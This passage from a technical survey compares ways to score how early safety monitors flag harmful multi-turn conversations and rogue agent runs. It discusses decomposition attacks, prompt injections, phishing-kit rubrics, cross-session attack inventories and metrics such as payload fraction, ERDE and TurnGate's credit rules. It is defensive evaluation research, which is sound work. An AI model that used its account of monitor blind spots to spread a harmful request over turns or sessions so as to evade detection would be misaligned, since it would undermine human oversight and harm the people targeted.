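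Other researchers count an early flag as a false alarm. Felicia and colleagues give no EIR credit for a flag before the divergence step, and say that a detector that fires this early "is terminating legitimate work". Shen and colleagues point out that the same harmless-looking messages can come from an attacker or an ordinary user. They penalise any block before the sufficiency turn, but the penalty shrinks as the block gets closer to that turn.

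The same flag can count as a false positive or an early warning, depending on how it is scored. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) monitors training runs for signs that a model is becoming broadly misaligned, and sets the danger threshold at a misalignment rate of 6 percent. When each checkpoint is scored separately, five of the monitor's flags are false positives because the model was still below the threshold. The paper also classes these flags as early warnings because all five came in runs that later crossed the threshold, which is the main reason to accept that description.

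### When harmful and harmless trajectories start alike

Whether an early flag is justified depends on how often harmless trajectories open the same way. Suppose a harmful and a harmless trajectory are identical through turn s. A monitor with no look-ahead has the same evidence in both up to that turn, so it gives them the same scores. If it first flags the harmful one at or before turn s, it must flag the harmless one at the same turn. A monitor whose scores are partly random has the same probability of flagging each by turn s.

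In the ten-turn attack, monitor W raises its flag based on the first two turns. If an ordinary user sends the same two requests and gets the same answers, W flags that user too. Improving the monitor can't separate the two cases at turn 2, because the conversations are identical up to that point.

Over many trajectories, this sets a limit on early flags. Consider all the openings on which a monitor raises its first flag before the onset of harm. If none of them is more than L times as common among attacks as among harmless trajectories, then

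early share ≤ L × false-positive rate.

When attacks and harmless trajectories open in the same ways, L is 1 and the early share can't exceed the false-positive rate. With that rate capped at 10 percent, the monitor could flag at most 10 percent of attacks early. When some openings are much more common among attacks, a monitor can flag many attacks early with few false positives. For example, if an opening appears in 50 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless trajectories, flagging it would give an early share of 50 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

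StepShield is close to the first case, because the violation is meant to be the only difference between a rogue run and its clean partner. StaticGuard flagged clean runs nearly as often as rogue ones, so its early flags were no evidence that it could predict the violation, and Felicia and colleagues were right to give them no credit. StaticGuard's EIR of 0.23 was also statistically indistinguishable from the 0.24 expected from random timing.

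The prompt injections in the Oxford benchmark are similar, since the harmful and harmless versions are identical until the agent obeys or ignores the injected instruction. A monitor that flags the instruction itself flags both versions and exceeds the cap. The monitors that meet the cap with high recall have to wait for the agent's decision, which helps explain why their interval credit is so close to their recall.

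On the decomposition attacks, by contrast, the sequential monitor flagged 88.8 percent of attacks early but only 8.0 percent of harmless trajectories, using thresholds set in advance. Some openings must therefore be at least 11 times as common among attacks as among harmless trajectories. In a smaller test with 50 attacks, the same monitor's scores after eight messages separated attacks from harmless trajectories with an AUC of 0.885. In some of those attacks, though, the harm may already have begun by then.

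The early signal seems to come mostly from what the attackers ask for. To check whether it came instead from the model writing the agent's side, which could have known the attacker's goal and given it away, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma rewrite that side of those 50 attacks without telling it the goal. The AUC after eight messages was almost unchanged, at 0.881, and the monitor flagged 40 attacks instead of 42. Of those 40 first flags, 34 fell on the user's messages, which were identical in both versions.

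These results support flagging early when the harmless users are like the benchmark's, who ask for ordinary tasks. Real traffic also includes people whose legitimate work looks like preparation for an attack. A company's security team might ask an agent to draft a fake IT notice for a staff training exercise, and a monitor that flags the draft in the password scheme would flag this one too.

Shen and colleagues built a harder set of harmless conversations for this reason. They took harmless questions about chemistry and cybersecurity that share technical terms with harmful ones, and used the same program that generated the attacks to pursue them over several turns. This produced 8,000 harmless conversations to compare with the 8,000 harmful ones. A monitor that flags early because of the vocabulary will have a high false-positive rate on the harmless conversations.

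### Refusal twins

Pramod and colleagues tested shared openings directly with the refusal twins described earlier, which copy a harmful trajectory up to the point where the agent refuses. They made three twins from each of 548 decomposition attacks. The agent refuses at the evidence onset in the first, at the goal onset in the second, and at a turn between the two, if one exists, in the third.

Each monitor's scores from the copied opening were reused, and the monitor scored only the refusal. Any flag raised during the opening of the original attack therefore also appears on the twins. The table shows the percentage of twins that Gemma flagged, with thresholds set to flag at most 10 percent of ordinary harmless trajectories.

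| Monitor | Refusal at evidence onset | Refusal in between | Refusal at goal onset | Flagged before evidence onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 28.1 | 56.4 | 65.0 | 28.1 |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 38.0 | 66.4 | 78.3 | 36.3 |
| Action-framed zero-shot | 45.1 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 45.1 |
| Action-framed sequential | 46.9 | 73.9 | 82.7 | 46.9 |
| Zero-shot | 85.6 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 85.6 |
| Sequential | 95.6 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 88.0 |

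The first numeric column is the cleanest test because the agent in those twins never does anything labeled harmful. When the refusal comes later, the agent has already committed to some lesser harm, and Pramod and colleagues treat a flag between that commitment and the refusal as valid. These flags account for nearly all of the action-framed sequential monitor's rise from 46.9 to 82.7 percent.

At the evidence onset, Gemma's action-rating monitors fall within the 28 to 48 percent range given earlier for most models. The true figure may be higher, because the twins use the older onset labels and relabelling moved many onsets later. Placing the refusal later would give the monitors more of the attack to flag.

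The twins show that an attack's opening doesn't determine whether the agent will do harm later, but they aren't evidence that the monitors were wrong about the user, who made the same requests in both versions.

Another problem is that the sequential monitor treats refusals as evidence of harm. Gemma gave refusals at the evidence onset an average score of 9.3 out of 10. The refusals typically describe the requests as appearing to be part of a fraud or an impersonation, and a monitor prompted to judge the intent of the tasks can treat that as confirmation. The action-framed sequential monitor gave the same refusals an average of 1.0, the lowest possible score.

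The action-framed monitor can also distinguish compliance from refusal when the agent decides. In a separate set of 582 pairs, where the agent either complied or refused at the goal onset, the monitor scored compliance higher in 561 and tied in the other 21. Its false positives on the twins come from flags it had already raised on the opening. A deployer could use the early flag to start watching the account and block only when the agent commits to a harmful action.

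## Measuring how much of the harmful payload was delivered

Interval credit treats monitors X and Y alike, but by the time Y flags the ten-turn attack, the user has had far more help. The payload fraction measures this difference. It is the weight of the harmful content delivered before the monitor intervenes, divided by the weight of all the harmful content in the attack:

F = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_m) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n).

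Here w_t is the weight of the harmful content in the response at turn t, n is the last turn of the attack, and m is the last turn whose response reaches the user. F is 0 if none of the harmful content reaches the user and 1 if all of it does. For an agent's run, w_t is the weight of the harm done by step t, and m is the last step that runs.

### Acting before or after delivery

If the monitor can withhold the response that triggers its flag, m is the turn before the first flag. If it acts only after delivery, m is the first flagged turn. If a human reviewer has to confirm the flag, the conversation may continue for one or more turns after it.

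| Monitor | First flag | Payload delivered if the monitor withholds the response | If it acts after delivery | If it acts one turn later still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| X | 5 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Y | 7 | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Z | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Monitor Y lets through twice as much of the payload when it acts after delivery as when it withholds the response, though it flags on the same turn in both cases. A slow reaction can also cancel out early detection. Monitor X flags two turns before Y, but if X's flag takes effect a turn after delivery, X lets through 40 percent, the same as Y when it withholds the response.

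A missed attack has a payload fraction of 1, because all of it gets through. The average fraction over all harmful trajectories, F, therefore includes the misses, which a mean gap leaves out. The average share prevented, 1 − F, can't exceed recall, since a flagged attack adds at most 1 to the total and a missed attack adds 0. Recall overstates protection by the difference between the two. If one monitor had raised these four flags on four copies of the attack, its recall would be 100 percent, but it would have prevented only 62.5 percent of the payload by withholding responses, or 48.75 percent by acting after delivery.

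Like detection lead, the payload fraction has no penalty for flagging too soon, so it also needs a false-positive rate beside it.

Evaluators also have to decide whether the total is what the attack would have delivered without intervention or what the harmful aim requires. In the ten-turn attack these are the same, but they differ if the user gives up after turn 6 with 40 percent of the payload. Monitor X, acting after delivery, then lets through 62.5 percent of what the attack would have delivered (25 out of 40), but only 25 percent of what the harmful aim requires.

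*HRGuard* uses a cruder measure, the share of dialogues that end before the assistant completes its fifth response. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, one version of its gate triggered in about 48 percent of dialogues and stopped nearly all of those before that point. A dialogue stopped at turn 2 counts the same as one stopped during turn 5, although the user may have received much more harmful content by turn 5.

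All of these calculations assume that delivery stops once the monitor intervenes, but many systems have a milder response to a flag. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) tested guard models whose flags only add a warning to the assistant's instructions. With no guard, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response in 86 percent of 132 malicious conversations. With Llama-Guard-3, which read only the prompts and intervened on about half of the turns, that share was still 61 percent. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which intervened on 76 percent of turns, it was 30 percent.

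Guo and colleagues also trained their own monitor, TrajSafe, to choose among responses such as asking about the user's purpose, steering the assistant towards a safer answer and refusing. It intervened on 40 percent of turns and reduced the figure to 10 percent. A replay that set the payload to zero after the first flag would have overstated the protection from each of these monitors. Evaluating interventions like these requires running the conversation live and measuring what the assistant delivers.

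### Choosing the weights

The weights in the ten-turn attack are given, but a real transcript has none, so the scorer has to choose them. The easiest option is to count tokens, which requires no judgement about content. But a command that deletes a company's database may be a dozen tokens long, while the agent's explanation of it runs to hundreds, so counting tokens would give the explanation far more weight than the command.

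Counting steps removes the effect of length but still treats every step as equally harmful. Felicia and colleagues make this assumption when they write that a detector flagging at step 4 of 20 prevents 80 percent of the harmful actions that follow, which is true only if harm is spread evenly over the run. In the ten-turn attack, five responses carry payload, so each would count for 20 percent. Monitor Y, which withholds the response at turn 7, would then appear to let through 60 percent of the payload instead of 40.

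A third option is to list the sub-tasks that the harmful aim requires and count how many the user has completed. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) does this for attacks spread over several sessions. Its rubric for a phishing kit has eight points, including one for a fake login page and one for an email that links to it. Isak and Dressman weight all points equally, which they describe as a convention rather than a principled choice.

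The results show two ways such a list can go wrong. First, it can count the same work twice. One point is for producing a login page and another is for a working form on that page. Across the nine models tested, the rates for these two points never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points, so a single piece of work nearly always earned both. Second, a run that delivered nothing could score 25 percent, because two other points are for a page and an email that contain no "demo" or "sample" labels. GPT-5.6 Sol produced no page or email in any of its 60 runs but earned each of these points in 21.7 percent of them, apparently because a page that doesn't exist has no labels.

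A fourth option is to have an expert or a language model judge what each response contributes. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) includes a suitable prompt. A judge model receives the harmful goal and one response, and rates from 0 to 1 how much the response materially helps. Refusals should score near 0, general background low, and actionable instructions high. Dividing each rating by the sum of the ratings would turn them into weights. However, the prompt doesn't include earlier responses, so instructions that the assistant repeats would count again.

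*Useless but Safe?* (2026) avoids double counting by measuring only the new information in each turn. It extracts a checklist of useful items from models' responses, then uses the checklist to measure a conversation's total value and the value each later turn adds. The paper measures help given to legitimate users, but the same method would work with a checklist of what a harmful aim requires.

Some of the harmful content may also be easy to find elsewhere. To account for this, Brown and colleagues measure misuse uplift in their benchmark of defences that track a user's history. Misuse uplift is the attacker's success rate with help from a strong, guarded model, minus the success rate with a weaker, unguarded model alone. They calculate it for whole tasks, but an evaluator could use the same idea to weight a single response. The evaluator would remove that response, let the weaker model attempt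 the task with the remaining ones, and measure how far the success rate falls. A response that the attacker could easily replace would have little weight, even if it looked alarming.

### StepShield's Tokens Saved

Felicia and colleagues built a score called Tokens Saved from token counts. For a rogue run that diverges at step s_r, draws its first flag at step s_d and ends at step n, the share saved is

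(tokens in steps s_d to n) / (tokens in steps s_r to n).

Tokens Saved is the average share of tokens saved over the runs that the monitor flags at or after the divergence step. The flagged step counts as saved because the monitor checks each action before it runs. For a single run, the share saved is 1 − F, with tokens as the weights and every token from the divergence step onwards treated as harmful.

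Suppose all ten responses in the ten-turn attack are the same length. The divergence step is turn 4, so seven responses count. Monitor X saves six of them (86 percent), monitor Y four (57 percent) and monitor Z one (14 percent). Z's score counts the response at turn 10 as saved, even though the user had the whole payload by turn 8. If the responses at turns 9 and 10 were ten times as long as the others, Z's score would rise to 40 percent and Y's to 88 percent, with no change in what the user received. Felicia and colleagues list treating all tokens equally as one of their limitations.

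Monitor W gets no score, because Tokens Saved leaves out premature flags. Like EIR, Tokens Saved leaves out missed attacks, so two monitors' scores may come from very different sets of runs. On the held-out runs, LLMJudge's score of 91.2 percent covers about 96 of the 108 rogue runs, while StaticGuard's score of 78.9 percent covers only about 21. The difference between these scores seems modest for two monitors whose EIRs were 0.89 and 0.23.

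The published rates are enough to estimate the average over all 108 rogue runs, with each missed run counted as saving nothing. The estimate depends on how premature flags are scored.

| | LLMJudge | StaticGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens Saved, as published | 91% | 79% |
| All rogue runs, if a premature flag saves nothing | 81% | 15% |
| All rogue runs, if a premature flag saves everything | 88% | 82% |
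| Clean runs flagged | 6% | 78% |

If every flag ends the run, the third row gives the right estimate. StaticGuard then prevents almost as much as LLMJudge, and its only drawback is its false alarms. Felicia and colleagues call the published figure an optimistic upper bound on the safety benefit of monitors like StaticGuard. It is an upper bound only if premature flags get no credit, because the estimate in the third row is higher.

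A detector that flags at random scored 49.1 percent on this scale, so a score of 50 percent is not evidence of skill.

Within a single response, the unit of measurement is the token or sentence instead of the turn. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each new sentence in a buffer until a guard model has checked the text so far, so the user never sees the sentence that triggers the flag. The guard flagged 90.5 percent of unsafe responses within two sentences and 7.41 percent of safe responses at any point. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) of at least 0.95 after reading the first 18 percent of a response on average. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures detection delay in turns for one dataset and in tokens for another. These figures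 show how soon a monitor reacts, but they include harmless words along with harmful ones, as do the withheld tokens that *AERIC* reports. Calculating a payload fraction for a single response would require a label or weight for each token or sentence.

### Additive and threshold harm

How serious a payload fraction of 40 percent is depends on how harm grows with the amount delivered. With additive harm, each piece does its own damage. For example, leaking 400 of 1,000 customer records exposes 400 customers. With threshold harm, the pieces do little damage until the user has enough of them. Someone with the first 40 percent of a procedure, for instance, may be unable to do anything with it.

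In the ten-turn attack, the user first has enough at turn 7, the sufficiency turn, so the threshold is above 40 percent and no higher than 80 percent. Monitor Y prevents the harmful aim completely if it withholds the turn 7 response, but not at all if it acts after delivery. If the payload were customer records, acting after delivery instead of withholding the response would raise the number leaked from 400 to 800.

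For threshold harm, the share of attacks that reach the threshold is more informative than the average payload fraction. Suppose monitor P lets through 40 percent of every attack's payload, while monitor Q blocks 60 percent of attacks before they deliver anything and misses the rest. Both have an average payload fraction of 40 percent, and if the attacks are leaks of equal size, the monitors do equally well. But if attackers need half the payload to succeed, monitor P stops every attack, while monitor Q stops only 60 percent.

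It is hard to know where to set the threshold. Isak and Dressman count an attack as successful if it earns at least half of the rubric's points, and they acknowledge that a different threshold would change their success rates. In the ten-turn attack, the response at turn 7 raises the total delivered from 40 to 80 percent, so any threshold above 40 and up to 80 percent puts success at that turn. A threshold of 35 percent would move it to turn 6, and one of 90 percent to turn 8. If an attack delivered its payload in ten equal parts, raising the threshold by ten percentage points would move success one turn later.

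Some attacks cause both kinds of harm. In the password scheme, each stolen password harms another employee, so that harm is additive. But the attacker may need only one password to log in to the company's systems, so the threshold for that harm is one password. An evaluator could report the number of passwords stolen and, separately, whether the attacker got in.

### Testing whether the pieces add up

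Even with a threshold, the payload fraction assumes that each piece has a fixed weight, regardless of what else the user has. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, is built from cases where this fails completely. Write I for the user's instruction and o_1 to o_n for the screens that the agent sees. Each case satisfies

harm(I) = false, harm(o_i) = false for every i, and harm(I, o_1, …, o_n) = true.

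In a case of this form, one page might mention a guest's nut allergy, another might list nuts among a dish's ingredients, and a third might assign that dish to the guest. No page is harmful on its own, but an agent that confirms the order puts the guest at risk. If an evaluator weights each page by its own harm, every weight is 0 and the payload fraction is 0 divided by 0. *SEAM* selects for such cases, so it shows that they exist but not how common they are.

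The value of a piece can also depend on who receives it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies attackers who question several AI agents and work out a secret that no single agent reveals. It treats the attacker's conclusion as a function of all the replies and the attacker's prior knowledge, so the same reply could complete the secret for one attacker and be useless to another.

A more general definition handles these cases by valuing everything the user has together:

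F = v(pieces delivered) / v(all pieces).

With additive harm, v is the sum of the weights. With threshold harm, v is 0 until the user has enough of the payload and 1 afterwards. In the allergy example, v is 0 for any one page and 1 for all three. The drawback is that an evaluator must judge each combination the attack passes through. For the ten-turn attack, this means judging the conversation so far after each turn.

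*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) offers one way to define v. It measures leakage by how much a set of answers raises an attacker's confidence in a forbidden conclusion, such as the correct answer to a harmful question. That confidence depends on all the answers together, so the measure accounts for pieces of information that matter only in combination. However, it requires assuming what the attacker believed at the start.

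Experiments on real models provide less evidence about how pieces combine than their headline results suggest. Guo and colleagues gave three assistants the same harmful objectives, either in one request or through a conversation planned in about four steps. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the assistant gave a harmful response.

| Assistant | One request | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
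| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85 | 86.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 42.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00 | 14.39 |

The increase is large, but it doesn't show that each turn adds more than the one before. An assistant that refuses the single request and answers the smaller ones would produce the same pattern even if every answer helped equally. The score is also one yes or no per conversation, so it can't show how much help the assistant had given by the second or third turn.

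The scenarios suggest that no single harm curve will fit every attack. Guo and colleagues classify 63.7 percent of them as capability acquisition, where the assistant fills gaps in a novice's knowledge or skills, and the harm is probably closer to threshold harm. Another 13.2 percent are operational scaling, where the assistant adapts a harmful scheme to more targets or formats, and the harm from each additional target is closer to additive. The remaining 23.1 percent involve building profiles of targets and could be either.

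Brown and colleagues broke difficult biology questions into smaller ones, put these to a guarded model, and had a weaker model combine the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0 percent of the smaller questions, and the weaker model got 41.6 percent of the original questions right. For GPT-5 the figures were 48.3 and 45.3 percent. These results look additive, but the close match doesn't rule out thresholds. If some questions get nearly all the help they need and others get almost none, the averages will rise together even if partial help is useless for any single question. The original questions were also multiple choice, so some correct answers would have been guesses.

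### Counting across a user's conversations

A payload fraction for one conversation can miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose the user in the ten-turn attack stops after turn 6 with 40 percent of the payload. The next day, in a new conversation, the user gets the 40 percent that turn 7 would have delivered. Each conversation scores 40 percent, which isn't enough to carry out the aim, but the user now has 80 percent, which is enough.

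The count across conversations should be a union and not a sum, so that repeated content counts once. If S_j is the set of pieces that the user gets in conversation j, the user's payload fraction after k conversations is

F = v(S_1 ∪ S_2 ∪ … ∪ S_k) / v(all pieces).

If the second conversation had only repeated what the user already had, the total would have stayed at 40 percent.

Brown and colleagues define success at this level, as flagging an attacker before they can complete a harmful task. The system then denies that user's later requests. This definition depends on timing, but their test doesn't measure it. They drew random histories of 10 to 400 queries from harmful and harmless users and tested whether a monitor could tell them apart. The AUCs reported earlier therefore don't show how many attackers finished before the monitor flagged them.

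Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps an inventory of the attack components each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain. Magnet permanently adds these to the user's inventory. It flags the user when the inventory includes a set fraction of the components for any one type of attack. The flag comes with an explanation, for instance that the user has five of the eight components of a phishing kit.

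The evaluation compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately, and the other judged the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history. Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its recall and F1.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
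| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Looking across sessions clearly helped, since both detectors that did so caught far more attacks with almost the same precision. The evidence that an inventory works better than a selection of messages is weaker, because the difference in recall comes to about five attacks if about half of the scenarios were attacks.

These are final-verdict scores, and Isak and Dressman don't report how much each user had obtained when Magnet raised its flag. Magnet reads a session's outputs after the assistant has produced them, so if its threshold is half of the components, the user has at least half by the time it flags. The user may have considerably more, because one session can supply several components at once. Suppose each of the five payload responses in the ten-turn attack supplied one component in its own session. With a threshold of three components, Magnet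 would flag after the response at turn 6, with 40 percent of the payload delivered. With a threshold of four, it would flag after turn 7, with 80 percent delivered. A monitor that judges the user's intent could flag before the user has obtained any of the payload.

A lower setting would make Magnet flag sooner, but some of those flags would count as false positives. The harmless half of the test set combines ordinary conversations with failed attacks, in which the user obtained less than half of the rubric's points. For example, if a user obtained three of the eight components of a phishing kit and never got any further, a flag on that user would be a false positive.

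## Weighing early, late and missed flags by cost

The payload fraction leaves out false alarms, and interval credit treats every flag outside the harm window as equally bad. A cost-based score assigns a weight to each outcome, so one number covers early, late, missed and false flags. The score depends on these weights, which researchers have set in very different ways.

Two of the older scores come from research on detecting depression in social media posts, where a system reads a user's posts in order and decides when it has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

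### ERDE

Losada and Crestani proposed the early risk detection error (ERDE) in their 2016 paper *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*. ERDE assigns each user a cost that depends on the outcome and on k, the number of posts the system has read when it decides.

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| At-risk user flagged after k posts | c_tp × lc_o(k) |
| At-risk user never flagged | c_fn |
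| Other user flagged | c_fp |
| Other user never flagged | 0 |

The delay cost rises along an S-shaped curve around a deadline o:

lc_o(k) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)).

The latency factor is close to 0 well before the deadline, 0.5 at the deadline and close to 1 soon after. A system's ERDE is its average penalty over all users, so lower is better. Evaluators usually set c_tp and c_fn to 1, which penalizes a very late flag as much as a miss.

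With a deadline of 5, the costs for monitors W, X, Y and Z on the ten-turn attack are 0.05, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.99. Monitor W does best because it flags first. Monitor Y's cost is close to monitor Z's, even though Y can still stop the user from getting enough and Z can't stop anything.

Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019) point out in *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* that combining accuracy and delay in one measure makes it possible to rank different systems. Eight research groups submitted 30 entries to eRisk 2017, the first shared task to use ERDE.

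ERDE counts delay from the start of the record, which is a fault for harm monitoring. If the user in the ten-turn attack begins with five turns of small talk, each monitor reacts to the same evidence as before but flags five turns later, and monitor W's cost rises from 0.05 to 0.88. Depression research may have no better starting point, because nobody has labelled the post at which the illness began, but a harm monitor's evaluator can count from the onset. With the onset at turn 4 and a deadline three turns later, the four costs are 0.01, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.95. Monitor W still ranks first because ERDE does not penalize flagging an at-risk user too soon.

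A second fault is that systems of little use can score well. Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018), in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications*, examined the eRisk 2017 data, which had 52 depressed users among 401. The organisers released each user's posts in ten chunks, so a system often had to read far more than five posts before it could make a decision. With a deadline of five posts, a perfect classifier that decided after the first chunk would have an ERDE of 10.60 percent. A system that flagged only the 18 depressed users with the shortest chunks, and missed the other 34, would score 10.61 percent. A perfect classifier that waited for the last chunk would score 12.97 percent, the same as a system that never flagged anyone (52 / 401).

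Later eRisk tasks released posts one at a time, but the problem remained. *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (Bucur, Cosma and colleagues, 2022) lists results for detecting problem gamblers, who made up 81 of the 2,079 users. The table shows one entry from each of three teams. The last row is calculated for a system that never raises a flag.

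| Entry | Precision | Recall | F1 | ERDE, deadline 5 | ERDE, deadline 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNED-NLP | 0.809 | 0.938 | 0.869 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| UNSL | 0.461 | 0.938 | 0.618 | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| BioNLP-UniBuc | 0.046 | 1.000 | 0.089 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| No flags at all | – | 0 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

With a deadline of 5 posts, the BioNLP-UniBuc entry beats the UNSL entry, although its precision implies that it flagged about 84 percent of the users who weren't gamblers. The UNSL entry scores worse than raising no flags would, because its typical correct flag came after 11 posts and was penalized nearly as much as a miss.

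Flagging almost everyone does so well because of how the penalty for a false alarm, c_fp, is chosen. The eRisk 2017 organisers set it to π, the share of at-risk users in the test set, and the 2022 scores fit the same rule. Flagging everyone after one post then gives an average penalty of about π(1 − π) per user, while flagging no one gives π. Flagging everyone therefore scores better unless π is so small that the slight penalty for reading one post outweighs the difference.

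With a deadline of 50, the UNSL entry moves well ahead of BioNLP-UniBuc, so the choice of deadline can decide the ranking. The deadline also matters in *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (Thompson, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2024), where one depression model for Spanish waits for at least ten posts before it flags anyone. Its F1 of 0.83 was the highest in the comparison, but its ERDE with a deadline of 5 was 0.486. That is worse than never flagging, which would have scored 0.456 because 68 of the 149 test users were at risk. With a deadline of 30, which it was trained for, the model scored 0.146, close to the best result of 0.140.

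Trotzek and colleagues proposed replacing k with the percentage of the user's posts read so far. The cost then grows at the same rate for users with long and short histories, but it also depends on what happens after the flag. With a deadline of 50 percent, monitor Y's flag at turn 7 of 10 has a cost of almost 1. If the user stayed for another ten turns of small talk, the same flag would come at 35 percent and have a cost of almost 0.

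### Latency-weighted F1

*Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media* lists several problems with ERDE and proposes latency-weighted F1 as a replacement:

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed,

speed = 1 − median of penalty(k) over the correctly flagged users,

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(k − 1))).

A flag on the first post has no penalty. The constant p controls how fast the penalty grows, and in the proposal its value makes the penalty one half at the median number of posts per user. The speeds listed by Bucur and colleagues fit a p of about 0.0078, which puts the halfway point near post 142. The UNSL entry's speed is 0.961 and its score is 0.594, compared with a score of 0.089 for BioNLP-UniBuc. A system that flags almost everyone can't score well, because its F1 is low.

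Suppose the penalty reaches one half at turn 10 of the ten-turn attack. All four monitors have an F1 of 1 on this single attack, so each monitor's score equals its speed: 0.94, 0.76, 0.65 and 0.50. The order is the same as under ERDE, and monitor Z still scores 0.50 even though its flag prevents no harm.

Using the median also hides slow detections. If a system flags 51 of 100 attackers at the first turn and the other 49 at the thousandth, its speed is 1. Like ERDE, latency-weighted F1 measures delay from the start of the record and does not penalize flagging an attacker too soon.

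### TurnGate's stopping objective

Shen and colleagues measure delay against the sufficiency turn. Their monitor, TurnGate, passes or blocks each response. A block ends the conversation, so deciding when to block is what statisticians call a stopping problem.

Here, t* is the turn when the block occurs, and t_suff is the sufficiency turn. Each conversation contributes one of five terms to the objective, and the monitor should maximise the average term across conversations.

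| Outcome | Condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversation left alone | t_suff = ∞, t* = ∞ | +u_ben |
| Harmless conversation blocked | t_suff = ∞, t* < ∞ | −c_fp |
| Attack blocked at the sufficiency turn | t* = t_suff < ∞ | +u_hit |
| Attack blocked earlier | t* < t_suff < ∞ | −c_early × (1 − φ) |
| Attack blocked later or never | t_suff < ∞, t* > t_suff | −c_miss |

The term φ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the penalty for an early block as the block gets closer to the sufficiency turn.

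A block one turn late falls in the same row as no block. This is reasonable for threshold harm, since the user already has enough to cause it, but too strict for additive harm. A block at turn 8 of the ten-turn attack would still withhold the last 20 percent of the payload, which matters if the payload is a list of customer records.

The penalty for early blocks, c_early, is harder to justify. Stopping an attack at turn 2 loses nothing of value. The penalty is meant to protect innocent users whose conversations open the same way, but the objective already penalizes blocking them through c_fp. If the test set contains enough of these harmless conversations, c_early penalizes the same mistake twice. If it contains too few, c_early is a rough substitute for the missing ones.

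The paper gives no numeric values for the five weights, although they affect which monitor is best. On the ten-turn attack, if φ rises in proportion to the turn, monitor W's block at turn 2 costs (5/7)c_early and monitor Z's flag at turn 10 costs c_miss. Monitor Z therefore scores better on the objective if c_miss is less than five sevenths of c_early.

To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues turn the objective into a reward for each turn. This reward differs slightly from the objective because the monitor earns u_ben for every response it passes before the sufficiency turn, even in attacks. With no discount for later rewards, monitor Y earns 6u_ben + u_hit on the ten-turn attack, monitor Z earns 6u_ben − c_miss, and monitor W earns u_ben − (5/7)c_early. A monitor that waits collects more of the u_ben rewards, and the extra reward grows with the length of the conversation.

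### Three credit rules for early blocks

For evaluation, Shen and colleagues replace the weights with a credit between 0 and 1 for each attack. A block on the sufficiency turn earns 1, and a late block or a miss earns 0. Their three rules differ only in what an early block earns:

- exact credit: 0
- linear credit: t* / t_suff
- squared credit: (t* / t_suff)²

The table compares these with ERDE on the ten-turn attack, where the sufficiency turn is turn 7.

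| Monitor | First flag | ERDE, deadline 5 (lower is better) | Exact credit | Linear credit | Squared credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| X | 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Y | 7 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 10 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ERDE ranks monitor W first and monitor Y third, while all three credit rules rank monitor Y first. Neither order is a mistake, because the measures were designed for different uses. ERDE is for finding people who need help, where a sooner flag is nearly always better. The credit rules are for interrupting conversations, where stopping too soon may turn away an innocent user.

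Linear credit is sensitive to the length of the attack. A block one turn early earns 0.86 if the sufficiency turn is turn 7, but only 0.50 if it is turn 2. Credit also drops sharply at the deadline. If monitor Y had flagged at turn 8, its credit would have been 0 instead of 1. This drop makes the score as vulnerable to labelling errors as any exact-turn score.

### TurnGate's data and results

The 16,000 conversations described earlier come from 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting questions, split evenly between chemistry and cybersecurity, with 20 conversations from each question. Shen and colleagues had a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, confirm that the labelled turn gave the user enough and that the turn before it didn't. They divided the data by starting question so that no question appeared in both training and testing. This prevents leakage, but the roughly 1,200 attacks in the test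 set cover only about 60 different aims, so the results are less certain than the number of attacks would suggest.

One of the harmless conversations is an academic discussion of the sociology of drug trafficking. Three of the monitors in the comparison blocked it, each at a different turn.

The next table gives results for eight of the 17 monitors, as percentages except for linear credit. The last four are differently trained versions of one small model, Qwen3-4B. The trajectory-trained version learned from a single label per conversation, while the other three learned from a label for each turn.

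| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Blocked early | Blocked on the exact turn | Linear credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3Guard | 13.7 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 0.159 |
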